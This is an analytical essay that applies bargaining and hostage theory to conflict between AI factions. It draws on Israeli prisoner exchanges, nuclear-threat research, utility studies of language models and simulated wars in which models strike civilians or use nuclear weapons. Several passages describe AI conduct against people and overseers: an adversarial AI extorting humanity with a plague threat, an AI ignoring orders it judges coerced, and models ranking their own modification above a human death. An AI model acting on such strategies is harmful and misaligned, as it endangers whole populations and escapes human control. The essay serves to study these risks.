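When Israel has made concessions for hostages, it has mostly released prisoners. In 2011 it released 1,027 prisoners to recover Gilad Shalit, a soldier whom Hamas had held for more than five years.

Some of the freed prisoners went on to kill Israelis. Ziad Awad shot dead an off-duty police officer in the West Bank in 2014. Yahya Sinwar became the leader of Hamas in Gaza and helped plan the attack of 7 October 2023. Hamas might well have attacked without Sinwar, so it would be wrong to blame the exchange for all of that day's deaths. But releasing an able commander can do more damage than paying a cash ransom, and no one can tell at the time which of a thousand prisoners will turn out to be one.

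Hamas and its allies took 251 hostages to Gaza that day. Israel got most of the survivors back through three further exchanges:

| Date | Hostages handed over | Palestinians released |
|---|---|---|
| October 2011 | 1 soldier | 1,027 |
| November 2023 | 105, including about two dozen foreign workers freed separately | 240 |
| January–February 2025 | 33, eight of them dead | Nearly 2,000 |
| October 2025 | 20, all living, with the dead to follow | Nearly 2,000 |

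Israel released far fewer prisoners per hostage in 2023 than in earlier exchanges, but the number rose again as fewer hostages were left. The comparison is rough because the later exchanges also brought ceasefires and aid, and because the prisoners released in November 2023 were women and teenagers, whereas those released in 2025 included men serving life sentences. Hamas also chose to release mainly women and children first. It kept soldiers and other men, for whom Israel would concede more and whose presence made Hamas's remaining tunnels harder to attack. Unlike the kidnapper in Selten's model, who has one hostage and one chance to trade him, a captor with hundreds can trade them in stages and keep the last few for its own protection.

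The family in Selten's model also wants only to get its relative back. Petersen (2026), in *How anger and contempt affect hostage recovery policy*, asks why Israel reached no further agreement between November 2023 and January 2025, even though much the same deal had been available for at least eight months and dozens of hostages were dying. Petersen argues that such a government also wants to punish the captors and may want to spare bystanders, and that emotions change how much weight it gives each aim. Anger leads it to put punishment above recovery, while contempt for the other side reduces its concern for that side's civilians.

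That may be part of the explanation, but calculation could have led to the same delay. After 2011, Israeli leaders had good reason to fear what a large prisoner release would bring. Netanyahu's coalition also depended on ministers who opposed a deal, one of whom resigned over the January 2025 agreement. Whichever explanation is right, taking more hostages does not reliably win a captor larger concessions. A mass abduction can make the other side so angry, or so worried about its future safety, that it fights on while the hostages die.

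### The Hannibal Directive

Israel's army had already tried to stop its enemies from taking captives to bargain with. In 1986, after Hezbollah captured two soldiers in Lebanon, it drew up the Hannibal Directive, which told troops to prevent an abduction in progress even if their fire endangered the captured soldier. Its defenders say it allowed troops to risk the soldier's life but never to kill him on purpose. Some soldiers understood it to mean that a comrade's death was better than his capture.

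The order makes sense only for a government that expects to give in later. A government that could keep a promise never to make concessions would have no reason to endanger its own soldier so gravely by shooting at his captors. The directive avoids the weakness that Lapan and Sandler identified because it applies in the few minutes before the government has a living hostage to bargain for.

Israel's Hannibal Directive, which ordered soldiers to prevent captures even at the risk of killing the captive, has mostly harmed other people. When Hamas fighters seized Lieutenant Hadar Goldin near Rafah on 1 August 2014, the army bombarded the area, and Amnesty International later estimated that at least 135 civilians were killed. Israel concluded that Goldin had died, but Hamas kept his body to bargain with until November 2025. The army withdrew the directive in 2016, but Haaretz reported in 2024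 that commanders had used it on 7 October 2023, when many of the captives were civilians. An AI faction that values human life would, if it followed such an order, be killing the people whose lives gave the hostage-takers leverage over it.

### When the captor is a government

Governments also take hostages, and they can use their own courts and prisons to do it. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, names China, Iran, Russia, Turkey and Venezuela among the states that increasingly detain foreigners to influence other governments.

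In Selten's terms, a government that holds foreigners on its own soil has almost no chance of being caught, so nearly any concession makes the detention worthwhile. It can wait, and it seldom needs to threaten death because years in prison are bad enough. *A very particular set of skills* (2026) adds that the other side's negotiators have to deal with a fraudulent but plausible legal process. An AI faction that governed territory could take hostages the same way, by arresting people.

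It can be hard to tell whether a detainee is a hostage. *Hostage taking or hostage making?* (2026) argues that only the way a case ends can confirm it. China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, in December 2018, days after Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the technology company Huawei. China denied any connection, but let both men go within hours of her release in September 2021. The denial was useful to China because a government that has made no demand loses no credibility if the other side ignores it.

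Refusing a trade is also harder when a government holds the prisoner. Jenkins notes that American policy forbids trading prisoners with terrorists but allows exchanges with governments. In December 2022 the United States gave up the arms dealer Viktor Bout to get the basketball player Brittney Griner out of a Russian prison.

### What makes a hostage valuable

Griner was already famous, but captors and families can make an unknown hostage valuable by publicizing his name and face. The conference paper *‘The hostage as the state’* (2026) argues that political hostages held abroad come to embody their country. A government that abandons one then appears to abandon much more than a single citizen. This helps explain why Israel exchanged 1,027 prisoners for one soldier whose name most Israelis knew.

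Foggett and Moriarty (2025), in *Media and Communications Considerations in Contemporary Hostage-Taking*, say that one of the first things relatives must decide is whether media coverage will help or hinder a release. Public mourning puts pressure on their government to act, but it also shows the captor how much the hostage is worth. In Selten's model, doubling that value, W, doubles the ransom. Silence keeps the ransom down but makes it easier for the government to leave the hostage in captivity.

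The captor must also be able to show that the hostage is alive. If the family in the earlier example thought its relative had only a 50% chance of being alive, the most it would pay in full would fall from 20 units to 10. Captors therefore have a reason to keep hostages alive and prove it, but swindlers can also profit by faking the proof. During the Lebanon crisis, two con artists who claimed to be in touch with the kidnappers got a down payment from the Church of England. Convincing AI-generated video makes such fraud easier, so a captor may have to let someone question the hostage to prove that he is alive.

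A hostage can still have bargaining value after death, as Goldin's case shows. Under the agreement of October 2025, Israel handed over 15 Palestinian bodies for each dead Israeli hostage it received. Israel was willing to make concessions for the dead because their families wanted to bury them, so Hamas could still bargain after it could no longer threaten the hostages' lives.

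## Threats against whole populations

Anyone who wanted to bargain with people's lives once had to catch them first. Schelling retells Herodotus's story of Hippias, the tyrant of Athens, who was besieged on the Acropolis by exiled Athenians and their Spartan allies. He had plenty of food, and the besiegers would probably have given up after a while. Then they caught the children of the besieged on their way out of the country, and Hippias agreed to leave Attica within five days to get them back. Schelling adds that someone who can kill children from far away doesn't need to catch them.

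### The power to hurt

An army can take a province by force, or it can hurt people until somebody hands the province over. Hurting works by influencing the victim's choices, so the victim must be able to feel pain or have something to lose. Drivers give way at a crossroads to protect their cars and themselves, but Schelling remarks that a threat of pure damage "will not work against an unmanned vehicle". Unlike military strength, the power to hurt doesn't cancel out when both sides have it, because one side's grief does little to reduce the other's.

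In most earlier wars, an army had to win before it could do the most harm to the enemy's people, because the enemy's army stood in the way. Schelling thought nuclear weapons mattered more for their speed and for removing the need to win first than for the number of people they could kill, since a victor with enough time could kill a defenceless population with ice picks. Even a losing side can now hurt its enemy terribly. A plague would also make this possible, so it would be most useful to an AI faction too weak to win by fighting, like the one with 1% of the world's resources in Christiano's argument.

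### Exchanging hostages

Rulers who distrusted each other used to exchange hostages to guarantee their promises. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) described the nuclear balance of terror as a massive version of this practice. Each superpower held the other's whole population hostage in their own homes to guarantee that the other would not attack.

The arrangement is stable only if neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back by striking first. A revolver let either gunfighter kill the other but didn't ensure that both would die, so each had a reason to shoot first. Schelling therefore cared more about protecting weapons than about protecting people. He called a weapon that could hurt only people "profoundly defensive", because its owner gains nothing by using it first.

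By the same logic, larger arsenals could be safer. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying the one it targets. If the country starts with 200 missiles, an attacker needs just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If the country starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400.

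Mutual deterrence through threats against populations assumes that both sides have people they want to keep alive. Missiles that can only destroy cities don't deter an adversary indifferent to human life, and firing them would kill people the caring faction wants to save. That faction would have to threaten something the adversary does value, most obviously its computers. But those computers also run the adversary's weapons, so destroying them would disarm it as well as hurt it. An American president could threaten Moscow while leaving the Soviet missile silos alone, but an AI faction may keep what it values and what controls its weapons in the same building.

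That makes the situation less stable than the Cold War balance. The adversary has reason to fear a disarming strike and may release its plague before it loses the chance. The caring faction also has reason to strike early, because only its side has hostages at risk. If the adversary kept backup copies of itself in many places, it would fear a first strike less, but the caring faction would have less to threaten.

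### What bombing civilians has achieved

Governments have often tried to coerce each other by bombing civilians, mostly without success. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape examined more than thirty strategic air campaigns, from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War. He distinguished punishment, which hurts civilians to make their government give in, from denial, which tries to convince a government that its military plan will fail. Denial sometimes worked, but punishment with conventional weapons almost never did, because governments accept heavy civilian losses for aims they consider important, and people under bombardment rarely turn on their rulers.

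Pape's account of Vietnam shows the difference. American bombing achieved little in the 1960s, when North Vietnam was supporting a guerrilla war that needed few supplies. In 1972 the North invaded with tanks, which needed fuel and ammunition. Pape thinks it then made concessions because bombers could destroy those supplies.

Japan is the hardest case. Schelling thought bombing and blockade had not been enough to coerce Germany or Britain, but he treated the two atomic bombs as the exception. He saw them as weapons of terror whose political target was the survivors in Tokyo. Pape instead attributes Japan's surrender to the naval blockade and the Soviet attack, which left it with no workable plan for defending its home islands. The bombs and the Soviet attack came within days of each other, so the timing alone can't establish which explanation is right.

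Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter tested Pape's theory statistically in 2001, using attempts at coercion from the air between 1917 and 1999, and largely agreed with him. Bombing worked more often when the target's armed forces were vulnerable, but the vulnerability of its civilians made no detectable difference. In 2000, Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman had objected to scoring each campaign as a success or a failure, since bombing that can't win alone may still add to other pressures. Serbia gave up Kosovo in 1999 after 78 days of bombing, but by then it also faced a possible invasion and had lost Russia's support.

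This record probably understates what an adversary indifferent to human life could get from a faction that values it. Nazi Germany and imperial Japan did not put their civilians' lives first, and the same losses would matter more to a faction that does. Conventional bombs also kill slowly enough for a society to adapt. Pape expected nuclear superiority to make punishment much more effective, and a plague that could kill most of a population is closer to a nuclear attack than to the Blitz.

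### Nuclear threats

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann disagree with Pape about nuclear weapons. In *Standoffs* (2017), they analysed 210 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to compel another state to do something. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger didn't have to use force. They separately tested 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995, which Perkovich (2017) summarises in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*.

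| What they compared | Success with the nuclear advantage | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threats by states with and without nuclear weapons | 20% | 32% |
| Threats with and without a nuclear monopoly over the target | 16% | 33% |
| Winning concessions in territorial disputes, with and without nuclear weapons | 35% | 36% |

With conventional strength, the stakes and other factors held constant, a nuclear state's threat had a predicted 29% chance of success and a non-nuclear state's 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only ten threats by nuclear states succeeded. Perkovich points out that three of those were the same demand, to withdraw heavy artillery from Sarajevo, counted once each for the United States, Britain and France. The United States could have killed millions of people, but its threats of force failed to recover small numbers of captives when it demanded that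 North Korea release the captured ship *Pueblo* in 1968 and that Iran free the embassy hostages in 1979.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) had already found much the same in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*. They argue that a threat meant to compel works best when the challenger could seize the disputed item anyway and would lose little by carrying out the threat. Nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing things, and may destroy the territory in dispute. Using them would also bring sanctions, isolation and new enemies. The challenger seldom has enough at stake to justify these consequences, since it is usually trying to gain something rather than save itself.

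The main rival study, by Matthew Kroenig, appeared in the same journal issue and found that states with more nuclear weapons than their opponents were more likely to win crises. Kroenig defended the result on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, saying it held up across many tests. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that about 85% of the crises in the data he used contain no coercive threat. Those data count the 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, though the United States had demanded nothing of the Soviet Union. They also don't distinguish between getting one's way by threatening and getting it by winning a war.

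A more awkward objection, from another Duck of Minerva post, is that success rates may not measure bargaining power at all. If strong states demand 90% of what is in dispute, weak states demand 30%, and both succeed half the time, their success rates are identical even though the strong states gain three times as much. Sechser and Fuhrmann can answer part of this, because a smaller share of nuclear states' demands in their data concerned territory or leadership (51%, against 72% for other states), but that is a crude measure of how much a state asks for. Kyle Beardsley argues in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15* that the comparison could also be distorted because ambitious states and states in dangerous places are more likely to build nuclear weapons.

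The newest reply, and the one that matters most for AI, is *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026), which separates crises that a target could have avoided from threats that take it by surprise. States usually stay out of crises they expect to lose, but a surprised target doesn't have that choice. The avoidable crises that still happen are therefore between evenly matched states, and their arsenals don't predict the result. In an earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), Downes and Glaser put the overall success rate of nuclear compellence at 30% and expect that a large advantage in the ability to do damage would help in surprise cases. An AI that reveals a finished plague along with its demands would be making this kind of surprise threat.

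Sechser and Fuhrmann's reasons why nuclear threats fail also apply less to such an AI. A plague would leave mines, factories and data centres standing, so it wouldn't destroy what the AI wants. Sanctions and a bad reputation mean little to a faction already fighting everyone who might impose them. The AI may also be fighting for its survival, which nuclear challengers rarely were. Their data also exclude demands between states already at war, the situation that matters most here. The low success rates they found are therefore weak grounds for expecting an AI's threat to fail.

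### Why such threats deter better than they compel

Most of these writers agree that threats of mass killing work better for keeping what one has than for getting something new. Part of the reason is the problems of timing and assurance that Schelling identified, but Perkovich also cites research showing that people will risk more to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A defender of the status quo is trying to avoid a loss, so its threat to fight is easier to believe than a challenger's.

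The evidence that threats meant to deter succeed more often than threats meant to compel is thinner than the claim's wide acceptance suggests. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats*, notes that the standard databases don't separate the two kinds. Researchers have measured the low success rate of threats meant to compel, but the higher success of deterrence is partly inferred, because nobody can count the attacks it prevented.

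If the pattern holds for AI, an adversary could protect its data centres by threatening to release a plague more reliably than it could use the threat to make its enemy surrender. Even that protection can weaken. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* describe "salami tactics", in which a challenger takes steps too small to trigger the threatened response. The caring faction might block one shipment of chips and later cut one power line, never doing enough to make releasing a plague a believable response.

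### What people and machines need

The two sides' vulnerabilities differ in kind:

| | People | Machines that run an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Food; most can survive for some weeks without it | Electricity; they stop as soon as the supply and its backup fail |
| Surroundings | Breathable air, drinking water, moderate temperatures | Cooling, which often uses water |
| Contagion | Infectious disease | Malicious software |
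| Repair | Bodies heal many injuries by themselves | Technicians or robots, spare parts, and chips from a few factories |
| Replacement | About twenty years to raise an adult, and the dead don't return | Quick copying, if suitable hardware survives |

Machines are easier to stop than people but harder to destroy permanently. A power cut can shut down a data centre at once, but the computers will start again when the power returns. For an AI faction, the closest equivalent to a plague would be losing the factories that make its chips. This would work slowly, because existing chips would keep running for years. It would also harm the faction that values human life, since its own AI needs the same factories.

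Many attacks on machines also hurt people. Hospitals and water pumps run on the same grid as data centres, so a caring faction that blacks out its enemy's region may kill patients there. A plague does no direct damage to machines, so, as Christiano noted, the caring faction can't threaten its enemy with one in return.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues more broadly that this asymmetry favours dangerous AI. He counts causing wars, pandemics and blackouts among the "asymmetric advantages" of out-of-control AIs over good ones, in a passage that Max Ra quotes in a comment on one of Byrnes's posts. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that even powerful, friendly AGIs (artificial general intelligences, or AIs with broad abilities like a person's) would often fail to protect people, because attacking is easier than defending,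 resources are limited, and people wouldn't trust the friendly systems enough to let them act. He doubts that better cybersecurity or international coordination would solve this. He thinks drastic measures might work, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, but considers them unlikely to happen.

Byrnes's argument is about whether a dangerous AI could kill enormous numbers of people. Whether it could gain by threatening to do so is a separate question. An AI that wants people out of its way gains by killing them, which Schelling would call brute force, and has no reason to bargain. A threat is useful only to an AI that wants something people can give it more than it wants them dead.

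The adversary also has reasons not to carry out the threat. If it still needs human workers to maintain its machines, the plague would harm it too. It could also carry out the threat only once. A captor can kill one hostage and keep bargaining over the rest, but a contagious disease doesn't stop at a chosen number. Schelling made the same point about cities in a nuclear war, which a government can threaten to destroy only while they are still standing. If the adversary hides its computers under a city, the plague would also kill the human shields that keep its enemy from firing.

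Proving that the weapon exists is also difficult. The caring faction may think the threat is a bluff, but a demonstration convincing enough to change its mind could help it prepare a defence.

### Yielding or resisting

Suppose the adversary threatens to release a plague unless the caring faction shuts down its AI and gives up its weapons. If the faction refuses and the adversary doesn't release the plague, the war goes on and 90% of the people survive. If the faction refuses and the adversary does release it, 30% survive. If the chance of release is 40%, refusing gives each person a 66% chance of survival (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30%).

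If the faction yields, everything depends on whether the adversary keeps its word, because nobody will be able to punish it for breaking a promise. Suppose 95% of people survive if it does and 10% if it doesn't. Yielding is then better only if the chance that it keeps its word is above about 66%:

| Chance that the adversary keeps its word | Survival if the faction yields | Yielding is better if the chance of release after a refusal is above |
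|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 80% | 78% | 20% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 62.5% |
| 20% | 27% | Never |

In the last row, a faction that cares about every life should still refuse, even if it is certain that the adversary will release the plague, because surrender would probably kill more people. The adversary can make surrender attractive only if the faction trusts it, and that trust may be hard to win. In Schelling's examples of successful surrender, the victor usually wanted something from the survivors. The Persian commander whom Xenophon served burned villages so that the people of the hills would come down, settle in their houses and submit to him. An AI that has no use for the people it has disarmed can't point to any such reason to spare them.

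The faction may also care about how people would live under the adversary's rule. If it counts a life in subjugation as half as good as a free one, yielding is equivalent to only 47.5% survival, even if the adversary is certain to keep its word. Yielding would be better only if the chance of release after a refusal were above about 71%.

Smaller demands are harder to refuse. If the adversary asks only for a shipment of chips, the faction keeps its weapons and can still fight later. If complying leaves people with an 85% chance of survival, it is better than refusing whenever the chance of release is above about 8%. But each shipment makes the adversary stronger, so a series of concessions that each looked sensible could leave the faction as helpless as if it had surrendered at the start.

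## What changes when the parties are AI systems

A commander who wants to know how many civilians an enemy is prepared to kill has to work it out from speeches, leaked rules of engagement and past strikes. But if an AI chooses the enemy's targets, someone who steals a copy of it can test this directly by showing it thousands of invented targets and noting which ones it would strike.

### Reading how much a life weighs

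Suppose the copy approves a strike on a fuel depot when 20 bystanders would die and refuses when 21 would. The adversary then knows how many people to keep around each depot. The caring faction also can no longer pretend to care less than it does. In the earlier bargain over 100 units of computing capacity, pretending gained the faction 15 units if the adversary believed it.

Exact knowledge may also save lives. In the example from Humphreys's model, rebels who couldn't tell a humane state from a harsh one accepted a one-in-four chance of an attack on the towns. If they could test the state's AI first, they would hide 60% of their fighters from a humane state and 20% from a harsh one, and neither would attack. On average, 80% of the rebels would survive instead of 76.5%. The rebels and the townspeople would be better off, at the expense of the harsh state.

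Researchers have already tried to read such weights from existing models. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had language models choose between pairs of outcomes, then worked out how much each model seemed to value each outcome. For a number N of lives from a given country, the value usually fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

with a and b differing between countries. If two countries have the same a, one life from the first is worth e^((b₁ − b₂)/a) lives from the second. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. The same model may deny any such preference when someone asks it outright.

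An adversary facing an AI like this would pick its hostages by nationality. The shape of the curve may matter more. Each tenfold increase in the number of lives adds the same value, so going from 50 people to 500 adds as much as going from 5,000 to 50,000. If the AI followed this curve in war, a few dozen people around a data centre would provide much of the protection that a whole city could.

The weights are less stable than a single exchange rate suggests. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, ran a smaller version of the experiment with five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They posed the same choices as plain questions or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Each model made 122,500 choices among 50 outcomes. The broad ranking hardly changed between settings, but for the median pair of outcomes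 the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. The rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of 1.89. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a modification of an AI above preventing one death for six of seven world regions, but for none of them when asked a plain question.

A stolen copy therefore predicts the original's behavior well only if the adversary can recreate the original's operating conditions, including its instructions, memory and sensor readings. Suppose the number of deaths an AI would accept varied as much as the price of a life did in that study. The adversary might measure a limit of 20 deaths in its laboratory when the limit in the field was 38. If it then placed 21 people around the depot to deter an attack, the AI would attack anyway and those people would die.

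A faction that discovers the theft can also retrain its AI. In a small-scale test, Mazeika and colleagues trained a Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority choices rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. An adversary still relying on the old copy would be as likely to misjudge the retrained AI as an adversary that had stolen nothing, and would probably be more confident in its predictions.

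### Agents that read each other's code

If both sides can read the program that makes the other's decisions, they can cooperate safely in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does than if both do. Each player can submit a program that cooperates only if the other program is identical to it, and then neither gains by submitting a different one.

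In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann finds no equally clear solution for threats. The target might visibly be unable to give in, which would make threatening it pointless. It is just as plausible that the threatener visibly commits to carrying out the threat, so the target gives in.

In the worked example, if A's program reads B's and pays whenever B is certain to kill, B should write a program that is certain to kill, which earns it 53 units. If A's program refuses to pay regardless of what it reads, B should write one that makes no threat, which leaves it with 35 units instead of 6. Each side therefore wants its own program to ignore the other's, and the other's to adapt. If both programs ignore each other, the people die, just as they do when both sides bind themselves at the same moment. Being able to read code doesn't settle which side gives way, though it helps a side that can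 fix its program first and prove that it has.

Being easier to predict may even be an advantage. Baumann describes an argument about AIs that can predict people perfectly while people can't predict them. The people can commit to refusing a demand and the AI will know it, but they can't see any commitment the AI makes, so they won't react to it. By this reasoning, if an adversary stole a caring faction's AI, the theft could protect the faction as long as the AI really would refuse demands. If the AI would give in, the adversary would learn that a threat would work.

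Checkable promises could also make extortion more effective. In the earlier plague example, if the adversary could prove that it would keep its word, surrender would always improve people's chances of survival. The proof might save their lives, but the adversary would use it to win the war. The proof would also have to cover whatever machine controls the plague, because an adversary could show an honest program while a different one controlled the weapon.

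### Why bargains may fail more often

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses a standard model in which war destroys part of the prize, so both sides should prefer some peaceful split to fighting. Let p be side A's chance of winning and d the share of the prize that war destroys. War is then worth p(1 − d) to side A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to side B. If the chances are even and war destroys a fifth of the prize, war is worth 0.4 of the prize to each side, and both prefer any split that gives each more than that. But if each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from war. No split can give both that much, so they fight.

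Goldstein thinks AI makes disagreements about who would win likely. Nobody knows how to estimate the chance of military victory from a score on a multiple-choice test. The weapons would be new, there would be no similar wars to learn from, and AI systems often behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar settings. This uncertainty also makes bluffing more effective than usual. Stealing a copy of the AI would reduce the uncertainty somewhat, but mostly by showing how the AI behaves in tests, and Goldstein doubts that it would behave the same way outside them. But Goldstein is writing about a war between AIs and humans, who may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Two factions that both rely on AI, and perhaps on similar models, could agree more about their chances.

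Two sides that agree on their chances of winning may still be unable to make a lasting deal. If one side's AI is improving quickly, that side will be able to demand better terms next year, so its rival has a reason to attack now. Goldstein considers sudden jumps in ability especially dangerous, because gradual change leaves more room to renegotiate. Some concessions, such as an AI accepting an off-switch or winning the right to improve itself, also change who would win the next dispute.

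Human shields are more useful around a data centre that is training a stronger AI than around an arms depot, because the data centre grows more dangerous while they hold off an attack. A delay of only six months might decide the war. An attacker that foresees this has a reason to strike early despite the bystanders.

Goldstein's third concern is that the usual limits on war may disappear. Enemies sometimes avoid the worst methods, such as gas or attacks on cities, because each expects the other to do the same. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so too.

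That expectation is easier to sustain when both sides have the same things to lose. An AI may have no civilians, cities or potential hostages. Goldstein suggests giving AIs their own territory and clearly separating civilian AIs from military ones. He also mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of a published price list, which could match each human city to a particular cluster of computers.

An AI faction that is indifferent to human life may still be vulnerable to hostage-taking if it cares about other AIs. *Utility Engineering* reports that GPT-4o valued the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans.

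### Fakes, deadlines and orders under duress

An AI that sees hostages only on video can be shown people who don't exist. Suppose an adversary holds ten people and invents another 990. If the AI knows roughly how many are fake but not which ones, it should concede about a hundredth as much for each person as it would for a hostage it knew was real, so the adversary gains nothing from the fakes. The ten real captives are worst off, because their videos look like all the others. The adversary might try to prove that they are real with an act nobody could fake, such as killing one of them in front of a witness.

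An adversary can also fake human shields. An attacker that estimates how many people are in an area from mobile phone use, as the Israeli army reportedly did in Gaza, might mistake a few thousand phones in an empty district for a few thousand people. This protects the target without endangering anyone. But once the attacker learns of the trick, it may stop trusting phone data from districts that really are full.

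Speed causes different problems. If an adversary gives an AI sixty seconds to surrender a computer network before hostages die, the AI has no time to consult its commanders, so they must decide in advance what it may concede. Goldstein repeats Schelling's warning that faster decisions bring more mistakes. Human shields also work only if the attacker notices them, which takes time. An AI that finds and hits a target within seconds may never learn that families moved into the building that morning.

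Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, also cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control. An indifferent adversary that puts such a system in control of its hostages removes the main reason to doubt that it would kill them if its demands were refused.

An adversary can also coerce an AI through the people it obeys, even if the AI places no value on life. The adversary could take the children of the officials in charge hostage and force the officials to order a surrender, which the AI would carry out. Requiring approval from several people, or a day's delay, would make this harder, but a day's delay is useless when the deadline is sixty seconds away. The AI could instead ignore any order it judged to be coerced. It would then be deciding for itself when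 to obey its commanders, which is a dangerous power to give a machine whose values might be wrong.

### Models in simulated wars

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated air wars, 30 with each of three models. In each simulation, one model played all six invented states and chose three actions for each state on each of 14 turns. The 30 possible actions included diplomacy, strikes on military targets and strikes on dual-use sites such as ports and power stations. Five were strikes on purely civilian sites, including a refugee camp, a hospital and a residential city. Drinkall assigned an expected number of deaths to each dual-use or civilian strike by averaging the deaths from three real attacks.

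| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian site | Such strikes per simulation | Expected deaths per dual-use or civilian strike, turns 1–4 | The same, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | About 1 in 6 | 0.90 | 12.5 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o | About 1 in 3 | 1.50 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | About 2 in 3 | 3.47 | 24.9 | 37.4 |

Even for LLaMA-3.1, strikes on civilian sites made up only around 1.4% of the roughly 252 actions in each simulation. The only statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. Half of the available actions were attacks, which Drinkall says may have encouraged aggression. All three models are now old.

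Averaged across the models, expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. This rise matters more for human shields because, if an AI directing a real war behaved the same way, shields would protect less as the war went on, much as happens when human commanders loosen their casualty limits.

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions. After one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

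GPT-5.2 came closest to behaving like a faction that values human life. In games without a deadline, it promised and showed restraint. Its opponents learned that they could safely escalate, and it lost all four games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, partly because opponents still expected restraint. Even when it used nuclear weapons, it tried to avoid population centres. Gemini threatened to launch at its opponent's population centres and was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but only because the simulation randomly escalated some moves to represent accidents.

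Those four defeats are some of the most direct evidence that visible restraint can be a liability. The games were biased towards that result, though, because a model could win by gaining the upper hand over its opponent but not by saving lives. Hostage-takers depend on deadlines, but the deadline games suggest that a time limit may make a restrained AI attack instead of giving in. Payne can't be sure that the deadlines caused the change, because the games that had them also used different scenarios.

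Games between two copies of the same model suggest that credibility alone doesn't prevent war. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 found each other highly credible, reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished the game by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible but played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. This is weak evidence because each model played only one such game, but credibility would plausibly speed up a war when each side believes the other will attack.

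Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a different method and found much less nuclear violence. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, single multiple-choice questions about what a state should do. The questions came from 151 expert-written scenarios, and the models gave about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalating a crisis, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

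Part of the gap between 2% and Payne's 95% arises because the first figure counts single decisions and Payne's counts whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap may reflect the difference between advising a state on a single decision and trying to beat an opponent.

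Three of the eight models recommended nuclear threats or use more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points, when the questions included a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. An adversary that threatens a whole population puts the other side in a similar situation, and might get a nuclear threat in return instead of a concession.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adversary with a perfect copy of such a model would learn how likely it was to attack, but not whether it would attack in a particular case. If the adversary surrounded a target with enough people to prevent an attack four times out of five, the model would still attack one time in five and kill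 them.

### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how its Claude models should behave, absolutely rules out a few acts, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. These limits restrict Claude's own actions and don't require it to prevent every such act by others. Suppose a kidnapper says he will kill a thousand people unless Claude helps him make a plague. Taking more hostages wouldn't help him, because the limit applies however many he holds. But most of what a hostage-taker might ask for, such as money, computer chips or the release of a prisoner, isn't covered by an absolute limit. In those cases Claude is supposed to weigh the harms, so the number of hostages matters.

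The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec leads to a similar result in a different way. It tells models not to adopt goals of their own, including enforcing laws or morality. A model that followed this wouldn't try to rescue hostages unless someone told it to, so a hostage-taker would have to pressure the people instructing it.

An absolute rule that the AI must never kill anyone itself would make it more vulnerable to human shields, since a single bystander could protect any target. If the developer had published the rule, an adversary could learn of it without stealing a copy of the AI.

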